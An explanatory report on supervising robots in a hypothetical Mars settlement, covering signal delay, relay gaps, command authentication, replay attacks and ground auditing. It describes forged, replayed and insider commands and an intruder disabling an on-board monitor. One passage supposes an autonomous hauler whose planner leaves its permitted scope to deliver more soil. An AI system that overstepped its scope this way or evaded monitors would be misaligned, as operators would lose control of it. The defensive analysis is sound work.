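# Monitoring and auditing robots in remote colonies to detect unauthorised activity

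## How distance and delay limit the supervision of robots

Radio signals from Earth take over a second to reach the Moon and several minutes to reach Mars, and a robot on Mars spends much of each day with no radio link to Earth. Operators on Earth therefore learn what a robot did some time after it did it, and an order to stop arrives later still. Monitoring such a robot means watching for actions that nobody authorised, and auditing it means reconstructing afterwards who ordered an action and what the robot did. Space agencies have run single spacecraft under these conditions for decades, but a settlement would have many robots working close to people. In *Space AI*, a survey of artificial intelligence in spaceflight, Wang (2025) argues that current and planned missions often exceed what continuous human oversight can manage.

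### A fleet and its records

An imaginary settlement on Mars has twenty robots. Twelve are haulers, wheeled machines that carry soil from a pit to a plant that extracts water. The others inspect pipes, clean solar panels and move cargo outside the airlock. A small crew lives on site, and a control room on Earth sends the fleet a new work plan every day.

The plan consists of commands, which are instructions that an operator sends to a robot to execute immediately or store until a set time. Deep-space missions rely on stored commands. Mishkin, Lee and colleagues, in *Integrated Human-Robotic Missions to the Moon and Mars*, describe single loads of tens of thousands of commands that control a spacecraft for weeks or months. Traditionally, each command carried a time tag. That worked badly for rovers, because nobody can predict how long a drive across rough ground will take, so later rover teams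 used sequences in which each command starts when the previous one reports completion. As a result, operators no longer know exactly when a command will run, which makes suspicious activity harder to detect. For example, a hauler that sets off at 09:40 may be following its plan if the plan only required it to leave after loading.

Telemetry is the stream of measurements and status reports that a robot sends back, such as position, battery charge and motor current. A log is a time-stamped list of events that a machine stores; the haulers, the relay satellites and the control-room computers all keep their own. An investigator can combine several logs into an audit trail, a record of who ordered what, what the robot did and when. Some spaceflight inquiries have lacked such a record. According to Gladden and Waggoner (2025), in *The History of the Use of Orbiter Relay at Mars*, the inquiries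 into the loss of two NASA missions, Mars Polar Lander and Deep Space 2, were badly hampered because no orbiter had relayed data during the descent.

The remaining tool is the behavioural baseline, a model of a robot's normal commands, movements and internal states. People or software compare new behaviour with this model. For one hauler, the baseline might include nine trips a day between pit and plant, higher motor current on the uphill leg and no commands at night. A drive to the fuel store at two in the morning would differ from the baseline in both place and time.

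Such a departure is only a reason to investigate. From here on, unauthorised activity means any robot action that no one with the authority to order it has ordered or permitted in advance. The definition includes advance permission because a hauler that swerves around a rock has no specific order to do so, and nobody would want it to request one.

### Signal time and contact windows

A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, about 384,400 km away, and equipment adds further delay. Trimble (2017), in *Key Differences in Operating a Rover on the Moon vs. Mars*, put the total delay for a lunar command at six to more than forty seconds, depending on data rates and communications overhead. This delay rules out driving with a joystick from Earth but still allows nearly live supervision.

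Mars is between about 55 and 400 million km from Earth, depending on the planets' positions in their orbits. A one-way signal therefore takes from about 3 minutes to a little over 22, according to NASA's *Mars Relay Network*. A question and its answer take twice as long. Mishkin and colleagues estimated that a two-minute conversation with four questions and replies would take more than two and a half hours.

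Supervision also requires a communication link, which a rover on Mars doesn't always have. The planet's rotation puts the rover out of sight of Earth for about twelve hours a day, and even when Earth is in view, the rover's own antenna can send only hundreds of bits per second directly to Earth. Curiosity and Perseverance, the two rovers now active, therefore send most of their data to orbiters passing overhead, at up to 2 megabits per second, and the orbiters forward it to large antennas on Earth. *Bandwidth, Latency, and 400 Million Kilometers* (Masood, Gupta and Vasisht, 2026) describes this arrangement as robust but intermittent and schedule-driven. Engineers call the orbiter's passage a pass or overflight, and the radio connection made during it a relay session. A contact window is any period in which a robot or its relay can exchange data with Earth.

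The relay network currently has four orbiters, one of which is only a backup. Most fly in low orbits, which give the highest data rates but short passes with long gaps between them, according to *Recommendation for the Next-Generation Mars Relay Orbiter* (Voss, Chamberlain and colleagues, 2026). Rover data reaches Earth about a dozen times a week, at uneven intervals that average 14 hours. Some orbiters can transmit to Earth while receiving from a rover. The others collect the data first and then turn their antennas toward Earth, which adds to the delay.

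Relay capacity is also limited. From February to May 2026 the network returned about 3.2 gigabits (400 megabytes) of relay data a day. Dividing that among the twenty robots of the imaginary settlement would give each one 20 megabytes a day and leave nothing for science or the crew's messages. Somebody would have to decide in advance which telemetry to send.

The longest gaps in communication with Mars occur around solar conjunction, about every 26 months, when Earth and Mars are on opposite sides of the Sun and charged particles around it disturb signals that pass close by. The disruption is shorter for radio bands that can work closer to the Sun. In *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, McBrayer, Chai and Judd calculated that the average disruption over eight conjunctions between 2034 and 2049 would be about 3 days if signals had to stay at least one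 degree from the Sun, about 12 days at two degrees, and about 20 days at three.

NASA stops sending commands to its Mars spacecraft when the Sun comes between Earth and Mars. It did so for two weeks in November 2023 because a corrupted signal could cause a spacecraft to behave unexpectedly, as NASA JPL's *NASA's Mars Fleet Will Still Conduct Science While Lying Low* explains. The machines keep working through such a pause on commands sent beforehand, although NASA JPL's *For Moratorium on Sending Commands to Mars, Blame the Sun* says the rovers did not drive during an earlier one. A settlement could hardly be as cautious. McBrayer and colleagues point out that a crew's activities have to continue whether or not mission control can hear them, and the haulers that supply the crew's water would have to continue too.

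A relay spacecraft at a stable point on Earth's orbit, well to one side of the Sun, could carry signals around it, adding about five minutes each way. No such relay is in place. The existing network has meanwhile lost the orbiter MAVEN, which NASA last heard from on 6 December 2025. The next conjunction soon interrupted attempts to reach it. NASA resumed them in January 2026 and declared the mission over in June (NASA, 2026).

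### The response interval

The quantity that matters for security is the response interval, the time from the start of an unauthorised act to the arrival of Earth's first corrective command. It has five parts:

response interval = wait for contact + signal time down + analysis + wait for an uplink + signal time up

Suppose one of the haulers leaves its route at 00:00 and heads away from the pit. The next relay pass comes at 02:30, and the orbiter forwards the telemetry at once. Mars is 14 light-minutes away. Analysts need 45 minutes to notice the departure, rule out a harmless cause and prepare an order to stop. The next chance to transmit to the hauler is at 04:00.

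| Step | Ends at | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a relay pass | 02:30 | 150 |
| Signal travels to Earth | 02:44 | 14 |
| Analysis | 03:29 | 45 |
| Wait for an uplink | 04:00 | 31 |
| Signal travels to Mars | 04:14 | 14 |
| Total | | 254 |

The order arrives after 4 hours 14 minutes. By then, the runaway hauler could have travelled 7.6 km at 0.5 metres per second, a slow walking pace. Today's rovers are far slower. Curiosity has driven about 37 km since 2012, only about five times as far as the hauler could travel before the order arrived.

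The speed of light accounts for very little of this delay. Of the 254 minutes, 181 are spent waiting for contact and 28 are signal travel time. If radio waves were instantaneous, the order would arrive only 14 minutes sooner, because the analysts would finish at 03:15 and still have to wait for the 04:00 uplink. If the link were always open but the signal took as long as it does now, the interval would fall to 14 + 45 + 14 = 73 minutes, and the hauler would travel 2.2 km. On the Moon, with an open link, the analysts' 45 minutes would make up almost the whole interval.

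The same effect occurs much nearer Earth. *The Carruthers Mission Concept and Performance* (Craig, Immel and colleagues, 2026) describes the Carruthers observatory, which studies Earth's outer atmosphere from 1.3 to 1.8 million km away. Its signals take only four to six seconds to reach Earth, but the mission plan allots it 12 hours of downlink a week, so an event on board could go unseen for days.

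The worked example also favours the defenders. The first pass comes after two and a half hours, but the present network might leave a much longer gap. The analysts finish with 31 minutes to spare. If they had needed 80 minutes instead of 45, they would have missed the uplink, and because operators normally send a rover one new plan per Martian day, the next routine chance could be a day away. The example also assumes that the first batch of telemetry is enough to reach a verdict. If the analysts have to ask for more, they have to wait again. An intruder could also time an act to begin just as an orbiter drops below the horizon, because passes are predictable and NASA publishes an interactive forecast of the relay network's activity for the coming weeks.

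Mishkin and colleagues noted that at the greatest distance, on-site automation can react to a change forty minutes before the earliest command from Earth could arrive. This lead is based on signal time alone. When contact windows are included, it grows to hours, and during a conjunction it could be two weeks.

Better relays would help a lot. Masood and colleagues calculate that three satellites in areostationary orbit, where each stays above a fixed point on the equator, would keep about 90 per cent of Mars in view. Voss and colleagues decided against that orbit for the next relay because data rates there are about a thousand times lower than from low orbit. For security, however, a slow link that is always open could be more useful than a fast one that opens for a few minutes twice a day, because an alarm and an order to stop need very few bits. Antennas on Earth would still have to be available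 to receive the signal, and they serve many missions.

### Four kinds of unauthorised activity

The hauler's departure at midnight could have at least four unauthorised causes, and each leaves different evidence.

In the first case, someone outside the operating organisation sends the hauler a forged command that appears to come from the control room on Earth. The control room's log has no matching entry, so comparing it with the hauler's log would expose the forgery, provided that the hauler's log is accurate and reaches Earth.

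A valid but unauthorised command is harder to catch. It passes every technical check, but the sender is either an intruder using an operator's stolen credentials or an operator with genuine access who orders something outside their remit. Both logs agree and look correct. The command's content or timing may show that it was unauthorised, for instance if it orders a robot to drive at an hour when nobody had approved any driving.

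An attacker may have altered the hauler's software weeks earlier, through an update or before launch, so that it drives off without receiving any suspicious command that night. The same change could make the hauler report that it is still parked at the pit, in which case its telemetry and log are unreliable.

Finally, the hauler may have gone of its own accord, without any intruder. Some robots receive a goal and work out the steps themselves, as NASA intended for its small cooperating CADRE rovers. Operators can limit such a robot to a task scope, meaning the places, tools, resources and times it may use. Suppose the planner calculates that a detour past the fuel store would deliver more soil, and the hauler takes it although the store is outside the scope. That action is unauthorised even though every command was genuine and the software is unchanged since the engineers installed it.

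A stuck wheel or a failed position sensor can look much like any of these, which is one reason the 45 minutes of analysis are hard to shorten.

### Robots beyond Earth in late 2026

No robotic colony exists anywhere. The two rovers on Mars are about 3,700 km apart, and each works alone.

The Moon is the nearer prospect. NASA plans a base near the lunar south pole, which *Moon Base* (Baird, 2026) presents as humanity's first outpost there. The agency wants a permanent human presence by 2032, according to *NASA says it's 'making a lot of progress' on moon base plans* (ABC News, 2026). Crewed and robotic rovers are to do much of the early work. NASA is also developing humanoid robots to help crews on the Moon and possibly on Mars. *NASA wants to send humanoid robots to the moon* (Paul, 2026) traces that effort through Valkyrie, a two-legged prototype from 2013, and Robonaut 2, which has been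 aboard the International Space Station.

China aims to finish a basic version of its International Lunar Research Station by about 2035. *Робособаки в космосе?* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Chinese researchers have proposed four-legged robots for the station. In their scenario, three robots work with three astronauts. The robots collect samples, maintain the living quarters and patrol the site. A patrol robot would help monitor the station, but it would also need supervision.

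Mars is further off. Starship, the rocket SpaceX intends to use to carry people and cargo there, first reached orbit on 28 September 2026. Foust (2026) reports in *Starship (finally) reaches orbit* that an engine shut down during the climb and that SpaceX ended the flight after less than two orbits. The company had not yet recovered and reflown the upper stage. A Mars flight also depends on refuelling one ship from another in orbit, which SpaceX had not attempted by August 2026, according to Space Daily's *The biggest unproven technology standing between Starship and Mars* (2026).

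Evidence about supervising robots in a colony has to come from other settings. Spacecraft operations are the best guide to delays, stored commands and contact windows, because a settlement would face the same physics and, at first, use much the same relays. Attacks on robots on Earth show which weaknesses attackers can exploit, although someone can usually reach those robots and switch them off. Simulations let researchers stage attacks that nobody would try on a working rover, but the results depend on which attacks and faults the researchers thought to include. Tests of AI models are relevant to robots that plan their own work, but most of those tests take place in software, without dust, worn wheels or a crew nearby.

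Engineers and researchers who accept all this still disagree about where the main protection should be. Some would secure the command path to stop forged and stolen orders before any robot acts on them. Others favour auditing from Earth, where analysts have time, computing power and records that an intruder on Mars cannot easily reach. Supporters of on-board monitors, which are software or hardware on the robot that checks commands and behaviour without help from Earth, argue that nothing slower can catch unauthorised activity while it is happening. Others prefer local oversight because the crew and other robots on site could see the hauler leave its route and stop it within minutes.

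## The case for securing the command path

The runaway hauler drove for more than four hours because Earth could only react after it had set off. If the hauler had rejected the command that sent it away from the pit, it would not have moved, and the response interval would not have mattered. This is the main reason to protect the command path, the whole route from the operator's keyboard to the software that moves the robot.

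Delay also does little harm with this approach. The control room sends one plan a day, so engineers can spend an hour checking it before the uplink opens. Once the hauler has left, it travels another 1.8 km during each extra hour of analysis. Checks on commands also tend to give definite answers. An authentication code either matches or it doesn't, while an analyst looking at unusual motor currents has to judge how much deviation is acceptable.

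Most kinds of unauthorised activity depend on the command path at some point. Forged commands and orders sent with stolen credentials have to arrive through it. Altered software often arrives as an update, which is itself a command. The exceptions are software altered before launch and robots whose own planning leads them to take unauthorised actions.

### How a robot accepts or rejects a command

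Authentication shows that a message came from someone who holds a particular secret. Encryption hides the content, and modern methods do both at once. *Authenticated encryption for space telemetry* (Savchenko, 2026) describes a compact scheme of this kind for emergency messages from spacecraft, and the same steps would work for a command to a hauler.

The secret key is a string of 256 random bits, different for every machine. The control room and the hauler each hold a copy, and they never send it with a command. To order a drive to the pit, the control-room computer takes the next number from a counter, say 5,001, and adds the time. It then uses a cipher with the key to turn the command, the hauler's identity number, the counter and the time into an encrypted command and a 128-bit authentication code. If anyone changes a single bit of the message, the code no longer matches. Someone without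 the key has about one chance in 3 × 10³⁸ of guessing the right code.

When the message arrives, the hauler checks that the time stamp is recent and that the counter is higher than the last one it accepted. It then checks the code with its own copy of the key. It stores 5,001 as the latest number and carries out the command only after all three checks pass. If the hauler stored the number before checking the code, an intruder could send a message with an invalid code and the number four billion, and the hauler would reject every genuine command as out of date.

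In the imaginary settlement, the logs might contain these entries:

| Event | Log entry |
|---|---|
| Operator prepares the command | Control room: 5,001, drive to pit, operator's name, time |
| Orbiter forwards it | Orbiter: 5,001, time of arrival, time of forwarding |
| All checks pass | Hauler: accept 5,001, time |
| Code does not match | Hauler: reject, wrong code, time |
| Counter is too low | Hauler: reject, 4,873 already used, time |
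| Time stamp is too old | Hauler: reject, out of date, time |

Rejected messages can show an auditor that someone tried and failed to send an unauthorised command. Radio noise can also cause rejections by damaging a message, so operators need to tell the two apart. NASA Goddard's *Bulk Security Standard for Spacecraft Communication* (2026) has the spacecraft correct transmission errors first, check authentication second, and report which step failed. A clean signal with a wrong authentication code suggests an attempted intrusion. NASA Goddard warns that error correction occasionally misses a damaged bit, which then looks like an attack.

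Because the control room and the hauler share a key, an auditor can tell from a valid code that one of them produced the message, but not which one. Public-key signatures would identify the sender, since only the sender can produce them. Savchenko decided against them because they need more computing and can depend on outside authorities that a spacecraft cannot always reach. Checking with Earth that a certificate was still valid would take a hauler on Mars at least 28 minutes at the distance in the example.

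### Replayed commands

An intruder without the key can still record a genuine command and resend it later, and its code will still match. A drive order that was harmless on Monday could send the hauler into a new trench on Thursday. The Aerospace Corporation's *Space System Cybersecurity Questionnaire* asks designers how they prevent the reuse of old commands.

Near Earth, a short limit on message age provides much of the protection against replayed commands. Savchenko calculates that a typical spacecraft clock, corrected twice a day, drifts by about 130 milliseconds between corrections. If another second is allowed for variable delays, a receiver can safely reject any message more than two seconds old.

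On Mars, a hauler with the two-second limit would reject every command, because the signal alone takes 14 minutes in the example. The hauler could subtract the travel time, which is predictable, but an orbiter may also hold the command for hours until its next pass. Savchenko notes that networks which store and forward messages have to relax the limit.

Suppose engineers widen the time window to 24 hours. The counter then has to stop most replays, and it does so well because once the hauler has accepted command 5,001, it will reject any copy, whatever the clock shows. But a strict counter can also reject valid commands. If two orbiters carry commands and the second is faster, 5,002 may arrive before 5,001, and the hauler will discard 5,001 as old. Internet security protocols handle this with a sliding window of recent numbers. The receiver records which of these it has accepted, so it can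 accept a late message once and reject any copies.

Counters also protect only the receiver that keeps them. Savchenko describes an attacker who replays a message at a second ground station that has no record of the first delivery, and recommends that stations regularly exchange their counter values. A hauler with main and backup computers would have the same weakness if each kept its own count.

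Neither safeguard catches a genuine command that is delayed before its first delivery. An intruder who controls a relay could hold back "drive to the pit" until a crew member is working there. The hauler would accept the command because its number is new and the 24-hour limit has not passed. Operators can reduce this risk by giving each command its own expiry time, perhaps an hour for a routine drive, but it has to allow for the longest normal wait at the orbiter.

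### Protection across several links

The Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems, through which space agencies agree common standards, has defined a Space Data Link Security protocol. It authenticates and encrypts the data inside each frame, the unit in which a spacecraft receives commands. According to NASA Goddard, several projects dislike having to change their existing ground and spacecraft software to use the protocol. Goddard's alternative secures the whole frame without changing that software. The June 2026 revision of this alternative doubled the authentication code from 64 to 128 bits.

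Link security covers one radio hop, and a command to Mars usually makes at least two. If the protection ends at the orbiter, anyone who controls the orbiter can change the command before passing it on. Delay-tolerant networking is a set of protocols for intermittent links, in which each machine along the route stores a message, called a bundle, until the next link opens. Its security extension, Bundle Protocol Security, can attach the authentication code to the bundle itself. The code remains valid during hours of storage, so the hauler can check that the command came from the control room. Anyone who controls the orbiter could still delay or discard the bundle.

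### NASA's rules and the 2 million km line

NASA's *Space System Protection Standard* (NASA-STD-1006A, 2022) requires projects to protect the command stack with encryption that meets at least Level 1 of FIPS 140, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment and software. The command stack is the whole chain from the first transmission at the operations centre to receipt and execution on the spacecraft. If the main link uses encryption, any backup command link must at least use authentication.

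Missions in deep space, which NASA defines as space beyond 2 million km from Earth, are an exception. They may reduce protections on the space link, including encryption and authentication, but only if the link faces little threat and the protections would place a "significant burden" on operations or on the mission's success. The exception covers only the radio link, so the control room still needs to be secure, and a project needs formal approval to use it.

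Of the two likely sites for a settlement, the Moon is well inside the line and Mars is far outside it, even at its closest. A hauler on the Moon would therefore need the full protection, while an identical one on Mars might qualify for less.

NASA has not tightened this rule. NASA's *Space System Protection Standard* (2020) contains the exception in the same words, and the original 2019 version already included it. The 2022 revision mainly updated references to other policies and clarified some of the guidance. The official catalogue still lists that revision as active and mandatory.

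The exception is defensible for a lone rover. An attacker on Earth would need a very powerful transmitter, and a mistake with the keys could lock operators out of a machine that nobody can visit. The extra data is a minor drawback. In Savchenko's scheme, the code, counter and time stamp add 224 bits, which take less than half a second to send at 500 bits per second.

A settlement would have trouble meeting the second condition because another robot or a visiting lander could transmit to the hauler from a hundred metres away. NASA's definition of a command link includes signals from a transmitter in space, which seems to cover a radio mast at the settlement. The guidance also advises crewed missions to protect communications inside vehicles and spacesuits.

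### What past incidents and flaws show

NASA justifies the encryption rule partly by incidents on civil missions and partly by its own experiments on spacecraft at the end of their missions, which showed that those without encryption or authentication were particularly vulnerable. The best-documented incidents involve two Earth-observation satellites, Landsat-7 and Terra. SpaceRef's *2011 Report to Congress* (2011) reproduces the account of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress:

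| Date | Satellite | Interference | Steps needed to send commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 October 2007 | Landsat-7 | 12 minutes or more | Not stated |
| 20 June 2008 | Terra | 2 minutes or more | All completed, no commands issued |
| 23 July 2008 | Landsat-7 | 12 minutes or more | Not all completed |
| 22 October 2008 | Terra | 9 minutes or more | All completed, no commands issued |

NASA and the US Geological Survey, which runs Landsat-7, confirmed suspicious events but told SpaceNews that nobody had successfully sent a command. It isn't certain that anyone tried. Grego (2011) argues in *Hacked Satellites?* that the Commission did not rule out a software glitch or an operator's error and had no direct evidence for its suggestion of Chinese involvement. The company that ran a Norwegian ground station mentioned in a draft of the report told The Register (2011) that it had no evidence of an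 attack on its systems.

It is well established that the Geological Survey learned of the first Landsat-7 event only when it reviewed the satellite's telemetry records after the second, nine months later. This detail matters more for a remote colony, since authentication protects a machine even when nobody is checking the records.

The protective software can itself contain mistakes. CryptoLib, a NASA software library, applies the Space Data Link Security protocol between ground stations and spacecraft running the agency's core Flight System. NIST's *CVE-2025-59534* (2025) records a flaw in its login code that allowed an attacker to run their own instructions. The flaw survived three years of human reviews until an AI tool from the start-up AISLE found it and helped to fix it in four days, according to *NASA spacecraft were vulnerable to hacking for 3 years and nobody knew*. That article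 raises the prospect of attackers seizing Mars rovers, but AISLE's *CVE-2025-59534* (2025) lists fairly demanding conditions for an attack, which required local access to the system and some action by a user. It rates the flaw's severity at 7.3 out of 10. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-22023* (2026) describes a later CryptoLib flaw that an attacker could use over a network without logging in, though it threatened the software's availability, not the secrecy or integrity of commands.

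Commercial robots on Earth have had worse problems. In September 2025 the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up system of four models from Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoid and four-legged robots. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* explains that an attacker within radio range could take complete control of a robot, which could then infect others nearby. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* lists weak key handling among the causes and adds that any real spread would depend on how owners configured and patched their robots. Nearly a year later, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reported two more ways to take full control of one model, with no confirmed fix.

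*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), another study of a Unitree humanoid, found that the robot sent telemetry to servers in China every 300 seconds and kept a connection open for updates and commands. This means the owner of such a robot does not control its whole command path.

These weaknesses are avoidable. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) contrasts Unitree's products with Spot, the four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. Spot and its operator's equipment check each other's certificates, each robot has its own encryption keys, and cryptographic signatures protect the robot's built-in software. A settlement that bought twenty robots of one model would need at least these protections. Otherwise, an attack through a flaw in a short-range radio could spread through the fleet long before Earth received the first telemetry.

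### Checking what a command does

A valid code shows that the sender had the key, but the command may still be dangerous or unauthorised. Several checks on Earth can catch such commands before the uplink.

One safeguard is to have a colleague with separate credentials review and approve each command an operator writes. In the strongest version, the hauler itself requires two codes made with different keys, so an intruder who takes over the computer that releases commands still cannot move the robot. Suppose each person has a 2 per cent chance of having their credentials stolen in a given year. The chance of both being stolen would be 0.04 per cent if the thefts were independent, but they probably wouldn't be, because the two people share an office, a network and many of the same emails. A reviewer who approves fifty routine plans a week may also stop reading them closely, so it makes sense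 to reserve the second approval for rarer and more dangerous commands, such as software updates, changes of key and drives near the crew.

The control room can also test the plan on a simulated hauler and compare its route with the areas approved for that day. The test has to cover the exact version sent to Mars, because an intruder who alters the plan after the test but before the computer adds the authentication code gets a valid code for the altered plan. NASA advises missions to protect the process that generates commands as well as the link that carries them.

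Software can apply such checks to every command. Ramsey, Gonzalez-Cortes and López-Morales (2026), in *Stargate*, present a firewall for the CubeSat Space Protocol, which at least 104 operational small satellites use. The protocol assumes that everyone on the network is trustworthy. Two messages can have the same sender, destination and service number although one requests a temperature reading and the other starts a software update. Stargate stands on the ground, between the control network and the spacecraft, and forwards a message only if it passes four sets of rules:

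- The sender may contact that part of the spacecraft, at that priority and rate.
- The sender may use the requested management service, such as changing the clock or restarting a computer.
- The rules permit the specific command inside the message.
- The command fits the mission's circumstances, such as an approved contact window.

The third rule could let the hauler drive to the pit but not to the fuel store, even if the same operator sent both orders.

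The team built a virtual satellite network that ran real flight software and tried 11 attacks, first without the firewall to confirm that each one worked. With the relevant rule switched on, Stargate blocked all 11. The median time for a message and its reply rose by 1.42 milliseconds, from 10.83 to 12.25. This added delay is negligible compared with a wait of several hours for an orbiter.

The test was small, however. Nine of the attacks concerned the first two sets of rules, and only one each concerned the content and the timing of a command. The researchers chose the attacks and wrote the rules that blocked them. They did not test rules about the mission's phase or the spacecraft's state, which a settlement would need to keep haulers parked during a spacewalk, for example. They also tested the sender check only against a rogue station that used its own identity number. The protocol has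 no cryptographic proof that a number is genuine, so Stargate needs authentication alongside it. An attacker who transmits directly to the spacecraft would bypass Stargate, a case that Ramsey and colleagues exclude.

### Whether delay protects a colony

Some people in the space industry think distance helps defenders. Christopher Stott, head of the lunar data-storage company Lonestar, says in Via Satellite's *Cybersecurity in Space is Hard; In Cislunar Space, it’s Really Hard* (2026) that "high latency equals high security." He argues that attackers often try huge numbers of passwords, and that ordinary internet connections break down when replies take too long.

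The signal delay gives robots on Mars some protection against password guessing. With a round trip of 28 minutes, an attacker who waits for each reply can try only 51 passwords a day. On the Moon, where the round trip is about 2.6 seconds, the attacker can try over 33,000, enough to find a weak password. Ordinary internet software would probably still work over the distance to the Moon, but slowly. If a robot requires a 128-bit code, guessing is hopeless at any speed, so the delay adds no protection.

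Colonies also might not rely on connections that time out. NASA is developing delay-tolerant networking so that messages get through despite long delays, and it could carry an attacker's messages too. An attacker who has stolen an operator's credentials needs only one message and no reply. The theft would take place on Earth, where the control room's computers respond at once, and an attacker using a compromised robot at the settlement would face no delay either.

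Meanwhile, the defenders have to wait for all evidence and corrections to arrive. Other specialists interviewed by Via Satellite expect security to be harder at these distances, because defences will have to work largely without help from Earth and equipment will have to last 10 to 15 years. Delay hinders attacks that need back-and-forth communication, but it gives an attacker with one valid command more time before anyone can intervene.

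### When the sender is compromised

The main difficulty with relying on the command path is an attacker who controls the operator's computer, or who is the operator. That attacker's commands have the right key, the right counter and a matching code. SpaceCOP, intrusion-detection software for spacecraft, is designed to monitor from on board because a valid command can be malicious. Rules about a command's content help only when the command breaks one of them. A dishonest operator who knows the rules could send a hauler along its approved route at an approved hour, knowing that a crew member would be standing there.

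Supporters of command-path security reply that engineers can limit what a compromised sender can do. The person who plans haulage can have a key that authorises only trips between pit and plant. Software updates can require approval from a second person, whose key stays in a separate device. Engineers can replace a stolen key and delay the most dangerous commands so that someone has time to veto them. An intruder would then have to defeat several people and machines to do serious harm, and each failed attempt would leave a rejection in a log.

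They can also point out that the alternatives depend on the same path. The control room has to send commands to update an on-board monitor's rules, set limits on what a patrol robot may do and choose which logs each machine sends home. An intruder who can issue commands freely could tell the hauler's monitor to ignore the fuel store before sending the hauler there.

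## The case for auditing from Earth

An intruder who disables the monitor on a Mars hauler robot before misusing the robot has to issue at least two commands. If the commands pass through the control room, its log will list them, and the ground station can keep its own recording of what it transmitted. An analyst can compare these records with the approved plan without relying on the hauler's own reports, which may be false if it is compromised. A compromised hauler can't easily alter files on Earth.

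Earth also has far more computing power. *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices* (2026) explains that spacecraft computers are too limited to run the best ground-based detection models directly. On the ground, engineers can also retrain a model as often as they like. In *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding*, Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) retrained their model every month on telemetry from two European missions, without any examples of past faults. On a measure that penalises false alarms more than missed anomalies, it scored about 0.70 out of 1 for each mission. But it was used to detect operational anomalies, so the score is weak evidence of how well it would detect attacks.

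A small crew can't include a specialist in every subject an investigation might need. For example, *Guardians of the Galaxy* (Abbasi, Falco and colleagues, 2025), the report of a seminar of 40 space-security specialists, points out that a radiation particle can flip a bit in a stored key and cause the same authentication failures as tampering. An attacker could time an intrusion to coincide with a solar flare. To tell a radiation fault from tampering, an analyst needs space-weather data and somebody who understands the electronics, and both are easier to find on Earth.

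Some attacks are also slow enough that a delay matters little. Abbasi and colleagues cite Stuxnet, malicious software that wore out uranium centrifuges in Iran by repeatedly changing their speed for brief periods. A similar change to one hauler's motor software might ruin its gearbox in two months. An analyst who compared that hauler's records with those of the other eleven could notice the trend, even if each batch of telemetry arrived 14 hours late.

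Mission teams already review telemetry from the ground. For the Carruthers observatory, Craig and colleagues describe software that checks readings against fixed limits after each contact and alerts on-call staff when one is out of range. Such checks are good at finding faults, but Roberts, Franke and colleagues argue in *AI-based Security Monitoring for Space* (2025) that they are less suited to detecting attacks, because attackers try to hide and the first signs may appear before any monitored reading changes. A hauler making an unauthorised trip to the fuel store could have a normal battery voltage and motor temperature.

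### Matching plans, commands and actions

Auditors can look for unauthorised activity more directly through reconciliation, matching records of the same events from different places. SPARTA, The Aerospace Corporation's catalogue of attacks on spacecraft and defences against them, recommends that telemetry include both accepted and rejected commands, and that operators combine this telemetry with auditing on the ground.

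An auditor checking the hauler would start with the approved plan, ideally a copy that the people who send commands cannot edit. The auditor would match each planned command with the control room's log of sent commands, then with the hauler's report of what it executed, and finally with telemetry that shows the physical result. The auditor also has to work backwards from the hauler's report, because starting from the plan reveals commands that somebody changed or dropped but not commands that nobody planned.

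Here are the records for one day:

| Number | Approved plan | Control-room log | Hauler's report | Telemetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,021 | Drive to pit | Same | Completed 08:50 | At pit |
| 5,022 | Load soil | Same | Completed 09:10 | 300 kg heavier |
| 5,023 | Return by north track | Return by south track | South track, completed 09:55 | On south track, then at plant |
| 5,024 | Unload at plant | Same | Completed 10:05 | 300 kg lighter |
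| 5,025 | No entry | No entry | Drive to fuel store, completed 23:40 | At fuel store |

Somebody changed the route in command 5,023 to the south track, which runs past the crew's airlock. Nobody approved that route. The last three columns agree, so an auditor who started with the control-room log would have missed the change. The authentication code was also valid, because the computer added it after the alteration. The change happened between approval and transmission, so investigators can concentrate on the control-room computers and the people who used them.

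Command 5,025 was not in the plan. The hauler accepted it, so the sender had the key. If the ground station's recording contains the command, somebody probably deleted it from the control-room log. If it doesn't, the command may have come from another transmitter, perhaps a relay orbiter or a machine at the settlement. Another clue will come the next morning, when the control room numbers its own next command 5,025 and the hauler rejects it as already used.

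Timing is harder to match. If a command has no fixed start time, the auditor must check its order and duration instead. A 900-metre drive at 0.5 metres per second should take half an hour. If it took two hours, the hauler may have met an obstacle or gone somewhere else on the way.

Legitimate operations also produce mismatches. An operator may add an urgent command by hand during a pass, or the hauler may stop itself because a motor overheats. Unless staff record late additions and engineers list the robot's automatic responses, auditors will spend much of their time on these mismatches. Reconciliation also fails when an insider gets a harmful drive approved as part of the plan, because all four records then agree.

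The audit needs little data. If the hauler executes 200 commands a day and each record takes 64 bytes, the daily total is about 13 kilobytes, less than a thousandth of its 20-megabyte share of the relay network. Even a direct link to Earth at 500 bits per second could carry that in under four minutes.

### How AISecMon learns from mission records

The European Space Agency (ESA) has funded software that could learn such relationships between records without a rule for each one. A consortium led by the company Telespazio Germany built AISecMon, the Artificial Intelligence Security Monitoring Platform, which runs on the ground. The team first listed likely attackers and attacks, then predicted which records each attack would disturb. This gave them a catalogue of five kinds of data:

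- telemetry, as the control centre receives it and as ground stations record it
- commands sent to the spacecraft
- planning files and orbit predictions, including schedules of future commands
- logs from ground computers, which can contain failed logins or unexpected file transfers
- outside data, such as radio interference and space weather

The team collected the first four from a working ESA mission. Nearly all the records cover the same period, so software can relate one source to another. The logs of the mission control system, which sends commands and receives telemetry, came from a different period, so the team had to analyse them separately.

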